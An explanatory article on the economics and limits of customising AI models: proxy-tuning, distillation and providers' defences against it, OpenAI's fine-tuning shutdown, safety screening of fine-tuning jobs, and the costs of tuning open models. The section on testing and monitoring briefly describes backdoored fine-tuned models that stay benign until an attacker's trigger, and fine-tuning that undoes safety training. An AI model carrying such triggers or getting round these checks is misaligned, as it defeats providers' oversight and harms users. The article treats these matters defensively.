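Training raised the open model's score by 12.2 points on the first benchmark and 8.8 on the second. Yet a customer with only an inference API could do slightly better than the trained model by sending the same tasks to GPT-5.5. Cognition designed FrontierCode around the same principles as its training, which may favor SWE-1.7, but Terminal-Bench comes from outside the company and shows the same pattern. Because the comparison is between models rather than methods, better prompts might have produced some of the 12-point gain.

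The gain was smaller when Cognition started from a stronger model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the same kind of training raised Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode. Even before that training, Kimi K3 outscored SWE-1.7, which got 42.0% in the newer comparison. A developer that skipped training in July and switched to Kimi K3 on release would have had a slightly better model by September than one that trained Kimi K2.7 and kept it. Customers who only write prompts can easily make this switch.

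Training seems most worthwhile when success depends on a long series of decisions that are easy to score but hard to put into instructions. It can also lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance. SWE-2 came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at 64% lower cost.

### Steering a closed model with small ones

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. A customer who could see all the scores could therefore adjust them and choose the token outside the model.

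Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, do this with two copies of a small open model. The developer fine-tunes one copy and leaves the other as it was. For each possible next token *x*, it then calculates

*s*(*x*) = *s*_large(*x*) + (*s*_tuned(*x*) − *s*_untuned(*x*))

where each *s* on the right is the score from one of the three models. The part in brackets is the change that fine-tuning made to the small model, and the formula applies it to the large one. Suppose the hospital's summary has reached the words "The scan shows a" and only two continuations are plausible:

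| Next word | Large model | Small, tuned | Small, untuned | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fracture | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| break | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The large model alone would choose the plainer word "break" about 38% of the time. Using the combined scores raises this to about 88% without changing the model's weights. All three models must share a vocabulary because the formula adds their scores token by token.

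Liu and colleagues steered larger Llama 2 models with the 7-billion-weight version and its chat-tuned counterpart. The combination beat the small chat model in every test except ToxiGen, which checks for toxic text, where the two differed by 0.1 points. *CPT* (He and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in training the small model alone, since it is then used in combination with the others. *CPT* instead trains it inside the combination, which requires frequent queries to the large model. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) counts those queries as a substantial cost and proposes a statistical method based on Gaussian processes to reduce them.

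All of this requires the large model's scores "across the entire output space", as He and colleagues put it. If the API returns only the chosen words, *s*_large is missing and the developer cannot apply the correction. If it returns scores for only a few of the most likely tokens, the developer can reorder those but cannot reliably promote a token missing from the list. An owner can therefore prevent proxy-tuning by leaving the scores out of its responses, and customers who only read the text will not notice.

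Some black-box adapters, small trained models that work on a closed model's output, need only finished text. For example, a developer might ask the closed model for several answers and train a small model to pick the best one. If the closed model is right 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five answers will be right about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The small model would reach 83% only if it always recognised a right answer. Five answers also cost about five times as much as one. If the closed model never gets the answer right, picking among its answers doesn't help.

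### Distillation and what it loses

Distillation improves another model instead of the closed one. The developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, sends them to the closed model (the teacher) and collects the answers, along with the reasoning if the owner shows it. The developer then discards bad answers and fine-tunes a model whose weights it holds (the student) to reproduce the rest. The developer keeps the student even if the owner later withdraws the teacher.

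In the original distillation technique, described in 2015, the student model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in the newsletter Interconnects that APIs do not expose the information this requires. Customers see the word the model produced but learn little about the other likely words. Today's distillation is therefore closer to training on synthetic data.

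In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on the outputs of larger ones, and many researchers thought this was a cheap way to improve output quality drastically. Stanford's Alpaca was one of the best-known examples. According to Chan and colleagues, critics including Gudibande and colleagues replied that imitation made the answers look better but did little for their factual quality.

Newer experiments use questions with checkable answers, so a confident style earns no marks. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, had two large open models answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, and kept about 283,000 correct answers from each. They trained students on the full reasoning, on a shortened version, or on the answers alone. With one of the teachers, Qwen3.5-397B, and LoRA training, the students reached these scores:

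| Student | Full reasoning | Shortened reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights | 86.2% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion weights | 52.8% | 50.6% | 39.0% |

Without the reasoning, the largest student lost 8 points and the smallest about 14. Training on answers alone also made full fine-tuning unstable. The largest student scored 55.0% and almost always wrote until it reached the length limit. The choice of student matters as much as the training data, since the Qwen and Llama models in the first two rows are nearly the same size but ended up 20 points apart after the same training. The critics of 2023 were right that copying does not turn a weak model into a strong one, but a student with good pre-training can learn enough to pass substantive tests.

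Anthropic found a similar gap on harder work. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report on the company's defences, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the exact reasoning lowered the student's score by 8.6 points, but the distiller still got a capable model. How much of that ability came from Claude depends on the student's score before training. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that exact reasoning taught students more than summaries did in coding and defensive security.

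Other losses are harder to measure. The student learns only from the teacher's answers to prompts that the developer thought to send. Lambert adds that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for reasons that researchers struggle to predict. He also argues that reinforcement learning limits distillation, because the student has to generate its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing. A closed model can still grade those attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists grading alongside synthetic data, copied reasoning and data cleaning as ways to use a stronger model's output in training. Judging whether a student has correctly converted an entire program to another language takes a more capable grader than checking a sum does.

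### The limits that providers place on distillation

API terms have long barred customers from using outputs to train competing models. Academics and small developers worried about these clauses in 2022 and 2023, but Lambert wrote in February 2026 that providers had taken no action against smaller model builders. That same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three larger ones, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

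Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to have made much difference to its next model. He estimates that the exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion tokens of worked answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model he helped build. He thinks the three companies' volume is large enough to improve a model meaningfully but doubts that it was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress.

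Providers then made the reasoning harder to get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence of a 90 to 99% fall in the data that distillers harvest. According to 许, Anthropic restricts how customers can alter or reuse a record of Claude's reasoning and uses automatic classifiers to block attempts to extract it. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

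These figures measure how much reasoning distillers extract. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student model's quality depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains. Extracting fewer tokens should therefore produce a worse student. But a 99% fall in tokens need not mean a 99% fall in what the student learns, because it can also learn from ordinary answers, which remain available.

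The defences have downsides for Anthropic and its legitimate customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake. Its classifiers block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need to see it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong.

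Researchers have also proposed making the reasoning less useful for training other models instead of hiding it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, shift the model's word choices so that a student model trained on its output learns less, while trying to preserve the original model's performance. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the reasoning to hinder distillation and add a watermark. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar recommendation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), advising companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. An honest customer who came under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing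 it, and so would be less able to complain than if the request had been refused.

The agencies named six Chinese companies and said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than Lambert's. Some of the supporting detail is unreliable. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). By mid-October the United States had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist over the allegations (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

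CNAS explains that the size of the benefit is hard to measure because a direct test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have. The crackdown provides a rough substitute by reducing the supply of distilled data. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, one of the six companies, missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said that new US limits on computing could push the launch into 2027. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. So far, the only evidence is of a delay, from a single source, and the chip rules will make any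 further effect of the crackdown hard to isolate.

### Blocked improvements and redirected ones

With an inference-only API, the hospital cannot train its twenty examples into the closed model to stop paying for them, or use reinforcement learning on its own cases to teach the model a skill that it fails at every time. What it can do is take the work to a model that it is able to train. The loss then depends on how far that model lags behind the closed one, and the gap varies greatly from task to task. Cognition's results for SWE-2 show both extremes:

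| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 (Kimi K3 after training) | Claude Fable 5.1, untrained by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

On FrontierCode, moving to the open model lowers the score by about a point and saves money. On Terminal-Bench 4, training adds a similar 5.8 points, but the open model still scores only half as high as the closed model. A developer whose work resembles Terminal-Bench 4 is better off prompting Fable 5.1 and forgoing any gains that training might have added.

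Limits on distillation also affect the redirected work. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, some of the closed model's ability passed into Kimi K3, an open model, and then into SWE-2, which an American company built by fine-tuning Kimi K3. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how large that contribution was. If it was large and the new safeguards hold, the next open models will improve more slowly, and fine-tuning them to a given standard will cost more, even for developers who have never used Claude.

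## Fine-tuning through the owner's API

A fine-tuning API lets the hospital train the closed model on its examples, so it no longer has to pay to send them with every request. Because the owner runs the training and keeps the tuned weights, it can refuse a customer's data before training and switch off the tuned model afterwards. The publisher of a downloadable model cannot do either.

### One job from upload to use

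OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the simplest kind of job, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers. The hospital prepares a file with one example per line, each pairing a request (the X-ray report) with the answer the model should give (the plain-language summary). The file must have at least 10 examples. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples and recommends starting with 50. If those have no effect, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers several of the same models on Microsoft's cloud, also suggests starting with 50 but recommends hundreds or thousands for good results.

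The hospital uploads the file, chooses a base model and starts the job. The provider then screens the file, trains the model and tests the result against its usage policies. One customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini job on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:31:07 | File validation begins |
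| 15:31:17 | Training begins |
| 16:18:34 | Tuned model ready; policy tests begin |
| 16:29:37 | Internal error in one test; second attempt |
| 16:59:38 | Internal error again; third attempt |

The third attempt also failed, so 47 minutes of successful training produced nothing the customer could use. Several other customers reported the same fault with unrelated datasets.

Customers control only a few settings. They can choose the number of passes through the dataset (epochs), the number of examples the model processes between adjustments, and the size of each adjustment. OpenAI keeps a copy of the model from each of the last three epochs. If the final version has memorised the examples and does badly on new reports, the hospital can use an earlier one.

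Customers can also train some models on human preferences between answers, or with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* has the customer supply a grader, a program that scores the model's attempts. In OpenAI's example, the model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score depends on whether its verdict exactly matches the correct one, and half on another model's rating of its explanation. The method needs some successful attempts to reinforce, so it cannot help with a task that the model fails every time. OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. In August 2026 OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training and planned to remove o4-mini from the API on October 23.

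### What the customer gets back

After a successful job, the hospital receives a model name that begins with "ft:" and uses it in requests in place of the base model's name. OpenAI promised customers in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that tuned models "remain entirely under your control", along with full ownership of their business data. This control lets the hospital decide which of its applications use the model, delete it, or use it as the base for further training, but it cannot inspect the weights to see what the training changed, merge them with changes made by another team, or run the model on another company's machines.

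Customers can sometimes train a model further instead of merging two models. The hospital could tune a model for Spanish and then tune the result for X-ray reports, but it could not combine two models that separate teams had trained. Microsoft lets customers copy tuned models between their own subscriptions, but the copies stay on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft trains these models with LoRA, so an exported adapter would work only with the base model.

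### A bill for three million training tokens

In November 2026 OpenAI charged existing customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. If the hospital trains for three epochs on 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it uses 3 million training tokens, which cost $75 on GPT-4.1 or $15 on GPT-4.1 mini.

The examples cost far more than the training. If a doctor who earns $100 an hour spends five minutes on each summary, 2,000 summaries cost about $16,700. If OpenAI's suggested 50 examples are enough, the doctor's time costs about $420, and training GPT-4.1 mini on them costs less than 40 cents.

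The tuned model is also more expensive to use. GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini*. A tuned version costs twice as much, $0.80 and $3.20. GPT-6 Luna, a newer small model that OpenAI does not offer for fine-tuning, costs $0.10 and $0.50. Suppose the hospital needs 100,000 summaries a month, with 500 tokens in each report and 200 in each summary. Without tuning, it must also send the twenty examples, another 10,000 tokens, with each report.

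| Model and prompt | Input per month | Output per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4.1 mini, report only | $40 | $64 | $104 |
| Untuned GPT-4.1 mini, report and examples | $420 | $32 | $452 |
| GPT-6 Luna, report and examples | $105 | $10 | $115 |

Tuning saves $348 a month compared with sending examples to the same model. These savings recover the cost of 50 training examples in just over a month and the cost of 2,000 in about four years. Because the price per token doubles, tuning lowers the input bill only if it cuts the prompt by more than half. In 2024 OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed had cut its prompts by 80% with a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

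GPT-6 Luna almost eliminates the saving. It costs $11 a month more than the tuned model but needs no training. OpenAI also discounts repeated text, which would reduce the Luna bill to about $25 plus a small charge for storing the examples. (The same discount would reduce the bill for untuned GPT-4.1 mini to about $152.) However, Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that Luna writes out reasoning before it answers. An extra 500 tokens of reasoning per summary would add $25. Luna would still cost about half as much as the tuned model, but the hospital could find out whether its summaries were as good only by testing both models on its own reports.

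Microsoft also charges by the hour for every tuned model that a customer keeps deployed, even if nobody sends it a request. It takes a deployed model offline after 15 days without use, though the customer can deploy it again. The hourly charge matters little to a large hospital but could exceed the rest of the bill for a clinic with a few reports a day.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's cut-offs for training overlap with the retirement of the models:

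| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned |
| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their tuned versions |

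Under OpenAI's published schedule, a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on January 6 will have eight days to use the tuned model. Some customers may be able to keep a model running past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through OpenAI's sales team. For everyone else, the recommended replacement is an untuned GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown on October 14. Digital Matters points out that customers got three months' notice instead of the promised six, and no explanation. The policy allows a faster timeline only for safety or compliance concerns. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had expected six months' notice for GPT-4.1. A customer who planned on six months' notice would have expected the model to last until at least mid-April 2027.

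OpenAI explained why it was ending fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. The hospital's bill supports the point about price. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, told his followers that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks developers have split into two groups. A few companies, such as Cognition, train models more than ever, while most others improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells products to the second group.

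Developers objected that better instruction-following does not cover everything they used fine-tuning for. One developer, in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, tunes GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and finds that prompts and retrieval do not produce a consistent personality. Another asks what to do about professional work for which general models are not accurate enough. These are individual reports without test scores, but they describe a different need from the one in OpenAI's email, since a model can follow a format perfectly and still get a character's voice wrong.

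In the thread about the wind-down, another developer asks whether the money and computing spent on a tuned model will be wasted. The hospital would lose its training charge of $15 or $75 and would have to test the replacement. It would keep its 2,000 examples, the expensive part, and could use them to test GPT-6 Luna or train another model.

### Where customers can still tune a closed model

Microsoft plans to keep tuned OpenAI models running longer than OpenAI does. Under Microsoft's June 2026 retirement schedule, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027, and can use the tuned versions until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. Microsoft has already extended the deadline for tuned GPT-4o models once. In February, davevoutila gave the last day as March 31, 2027, and the June schedule moved it to October 1.

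OpenAI keeps the weights of a tuned model, so a customer who wants to move to Microsoft has to upload the examples and train again. Under Microsoft's June schedule, training on GPT-4.1 ended for new fine-tuning customers on October 14, 2026, when Microsoft retired the base model. OpenAI announced its own shutdown of GPT-4.1 the same day, so new customers who waited for that announcement were too late to switch, unless Microsoft has moved the date again.

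Microsoft was still expanding its fine-tuning service shortly before OpenAI began to close its own. In April 2026 it added three more models that customers could use as graders, as well as cheaper training for o4-mini (Microsoft, 2026). By May its list of tunable closed models included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 only in private preview. The list also included Ministral-3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, though Microsoft groups it with the open models.

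Google, unlike OpenAI, has recently added a tunable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the other tunable closed models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon, are well behind their owners' best. OpenAI's November price list includes GPT-6.2 Astra but gives a training price only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025. A customer therefore often has to choose between training an old model and prompting a new one. In the economic model's terms, OpenAI lowered openness while newer models raised the starting performance. The hospital can no longer train a model, but it may get a better summary for less money than in 2025. A developer whose task has not benefited from the newer models has lost the ability to train and gained nothing to offset it.

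### Judging data before its effect is known

Providers that offer fine-tuning filter customers' data for harmful text, but the danger is what the model will do after training, and the same text can teach it different things. A model trained to label a thousand violent threats as "threat" learns to recognise threats, while one trained to give those threats as answers learns to write them. A filter that only counts violent passages would treat both training files the same way.

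OpenAI has blocked training files from honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who uses models to classify political discourse says OpenAI rejected a training file that contained crude language and political debate, although it had previously accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer whose file was rejected as unsafe says that its content is clean and that OpenAI has not explained what triggers the blocks. Another customer complains that OpenAI can block a dataset a month after accepting it, when the customer has already spent time and money on it.

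Even a fairly accurate filter can block many more honest customers than dishonest ones, because most customers are honest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, and the filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It blocks 90 harmful jobs and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless jobs for every harmful one. A stricter filter would catch some of the remaining ten harmful jobs but also block more harmless ones.

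*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset may also appear completely harmless. Researchers found in 2023 that a few examples can undo a model's safety training. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that current defences of fine-tuning APIs have basic limits.

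### Testing, monitoring and vetting

Testing the model after training addresses the filter's main weakness, because it shows the provider how the data changed the model's behavior. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If the model misses one, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft also screens the data first and tests the model before the customer can deploy it. It does not charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data.

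The results of such tests vary because a model's output and its training are both partly random, so two runs on the same data can give different safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines this variation in 150 saved versions of tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets. If a provider allows up to six bad answers in 100 prompts, a model that gives bad answers to 5% of prompts on average will still fail about 23% of the time by chance. Using more prompts reduces this problem but takes longer and costs more.

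Faults in the tests have the same effect on customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and the new model failed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests the fault was in its system. According to a participant in the thread with the job log, the tuned model must still refuse harmful requests in the tests, but the initial screening may reject a training file that includes harmful requests and refusals to preserve that behaviour.

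Some dangerous models could pass the tests anyway. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes models that appear benign until they receive a trigger known only to the attacker. Testers are unlikely to use the right trigger by chance. The provider may still catch such a model by monitoring its use, because the attacker has to send the trigger through the provider's service to get the harmful answer. If the provider detects that the answer is harmful, it can block the answer or close the account. It could not do this if the attacker had downloaded the model.

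A provider can also vet the customer, which helps when the same data could serve good or bad purposes. OpenAI already does this for two specialised models in its "Trusted Access" programmes, GPT-6 Cyber for security work and GPT-6 Rosalind for the life sciences. OpenAI decides what the models specialise in, and vetted customers send prompts. Its price list has no training price for either model. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. Vetting lets a security researcher use a specialised model without anyone having to screen training data, but it doesn't help a researcher whose task calls for different training.

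A customer approved for one purpose may not be approved for another. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) writes on behalf of an organisation that had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on its deployed models. Microsoft's training checks still rejected the organisation's data because of violent content. Ayala explains that the organisation could not remove the flagged examples because it was training a classifier that needed them.

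## Gated and open weights: what fine-tuning costs once the model can be downloaded

The organisation whose violent examples failed Microsoft's checks wanted to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. With a downloadable model, it could have trained one without asking the developer to approve the data. It would still have had to pay for labelled examples, chips and staff. Companies published costs for several such projects in 2026, ranging from $17 to $40 million.

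### A classifier for $17

In September 2026 a classification model called Jev became popular with programmers. Leading language models can do the same job, but *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) explains that Jev does it much faster and more cheaply. Raschka thinks a purpose-built classifier would probably do at least as well on a single narrow task. Together AI, which runs and trains open models for paying customers, shows them how to make a similar classifier in *How to train your own Jev for $17* (2026). The guide starts from Qwen3.5 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

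The $17 training charge is probably the smallest part of the bill. Together AI charges for training by the token and separately, by the minute, for hosting the tuned model on dedicated chips. If the classifier needs 5,000 labelled examples, and a reviewer earning $30 an hour spends 30 seconds on each, the labels would cost $1,250, more than 70 times as much as the training. An organisation with a record of past moderation decisions may already have these labels.

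Hosting can also quickly cost more than training. Beam, which rents out chips, charges $1.30 an hour for an Nvidia A100, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), an article on Beam's own blog. At that price, a classifier that occupies one A100 around the clock costs another $17 every 13 hours, or about $950 a month.

### Tuning a trillion weights

Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, trains only LoRA adapters, on open models with up to a trillion weights. Huynh lists its July 17, 2026 prices. The last two columns show what the hospital's job from the previous section (2,000 examples of 500 tokens, each used three times) and a larger job would cost at those prices.

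| Model | Weights | Price per million training tokens | Hospital's 3 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $1.32 | $22 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | $1.18 | $3.53 | $59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | $6.60 | $19.80 | $330 |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion | $4.84 | $14.52 | $242 |

OpenAI charged $75 for the hospital's job on GPT-4.1 and $15 on GPT-4.1 mini. Training an open model with a trillion weights therefore costs about as much as training OpenAI's small model from 2025. The comparison is approximate because each model divides text into tokens differently and because Thinking Machines had announced price cuts by October. The doctor's time for writing the examples, about $16,700, still costs more than a thousand times as much as training the open model.

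Reinforcement learning costs more. If the hospital has Kimi K2.6 write 16 summaries of each of 1,000 reports, at 2,000 tokens per attempt including the reasoning, the model generates 32 million tokens. Generating them costs $176 at $5.49 per million, and training on them costs $155. Ten rounds would cost about $3,300, still much less than the doctor's time.

A developer with a small model can save money by renting chips directly. Huynh estimates that training an 8-billion-weight model on 50 million tokens takes about $4.55 of A100 time, compared with $22 on Tinker. The saving wouldn't pay for an hour of an engineer's work, so it matters only to teams that train often. Renters also pay for idle chips. Huynh puts the break-even point at 40 to 50% use, but at the article's own prices, it is lower for this model. An A100 that can process 14 million tokens an hour matches Tinker's price at about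 3 million an hour, or 21% of its capacity.

At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model occupies 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running them at $1.30 an hour per chip would cost about $23,700 a month. Quantization to half a byte per weight would reduce this to seven chips and about $6,600. Paying by the token would be much cheaper for the hospital. Its 100,000 monthly summaries contain 20 million output tokens, which would cost $110 at Tinker's price for generated text, plus a charge for reading the reports. GPT-6 Luna does the whole job for $115, so the hospital needs a reason other than price to choose the open model.

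The cost of the expertise needed for fine-tuning may also be falling. In Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM*, a user gives Anthropic's coding agent a one-sentence request to tune a model. The agent checks the dataset, chooses the chips, submits the job and reports the estimated cost, but someone still has to judge whether the tuned model is any good.

### Thomson's $40 million

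Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns the Westlaw legal database and the Reuters news agency, announced in August that it had invested $40 million in staff and computing to build its own model, Thomson. The larger version started from Qwen3.5-397B, according to *Thomson*, the technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues. The final training run lasted three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time, or about 1% of the total. Most of the rest went on experiments, infrastructure and research that the company can reuse. The technical team had at most three dozen people and never used more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at once.

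Expert judgement was also expensive. In *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), partner-level lawyers worked full-time for months on scoring guides for difficult research questions, and other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. If they spent 5,000 hours at $300 an hour, the comparisons alone cost $1.5 million, more than three times as much as the final run. Experts also disagree. On one legal benchmark, three experts scoring the same answers out of ten differed by nearly two points on average, so the team also had to measure agreement and rewrite unclear instructions. Kardos-Nyheim concludes that data and expertise limit such projects more than computing does.

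The project depended on having the weights. Training on a specialised subject can make a model forget other skills. Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, reports that one of the most successful remedies was to train the model hard on new tasks and then blend the new weights with the old. In the simplest kind of blend,

*W* = (1 − λ)*W*_original + λ*W*_trained

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the training to keep. The researchers also adjusted weights to weaken internal patterns associated with unwanted behaviour. A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning API cannot do either.

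Chen and colleagues tested Thomson against its starting point and other models:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Training raised the law score by 5.1 points and lowered the coding score by 4. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, came within 0.3 points of Thomson in law without any training by Thomson Reuters. A firm that cared only about these legal scores could have gotten most of the gain by switching base models.

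The benchmarks may not measure whether citations support the claims, which is what the company's customers most want. Kardos-Nyheim reports that sources supported 83% of the claims in Thomson's research reports, compared with 65% and 68% for two leading closed models. But Thomson searched Westlaw and another in-house legal library while the closed models searched the open web, so part of the difference probably comes from the libraries.

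Switching base models is also part of Thomson Reuters' plan. The company has changed Thomson's base model many times, and each time it could keep its data, scoring guides and tests. It also still rents closed models. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers, still relies mostly on Claude.

The training run is a small part of the bill in all three projects:

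| Project | Cost of the training run | Likely largest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 4 billion weights | $17 | Labelled examples, or hosting if it runs all day |
| Hospital's adapter for a trillion-weight model | About $15 | Doctor's time, about $16,700 |
| Thomson | Under $450,000 | Research, infrastructure and experiments, within a total of about $40 million |

Publishing weights therefore does little to reduce the largest costs. It mainly lets others do more, such as blend weights or train on data that a provider would reject.

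### Writing the training loop without owning chips

A training program repeats the same few steps many times, and only some of them need expensive chips. Tinker runs those steps on its own machines. The customer's program can run on an ordinary computer, where it holds the data and decides what happens next. As Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains, it controls the training through four functions:

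- `sample` makes the model generate text.
- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model, measures the error, and calculates how a small change in each trained number would affect it. These results are known as gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to adjust the numbers in the LoRA adapter.
- `save_state` stores the current state of the training, so that the customer can return to it later.

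The hospital might train on its 2,000 summaries in batches of 50. For each batch, its program calls `forward_backward` and then `optim_step`, so one pass through the data takes 40 rounds and three passes take 120. After each pass, the hospital can call `save_state`, use `sample` to summarise reports it kept out of the training, and ask a doctor whether the summaries have improved.

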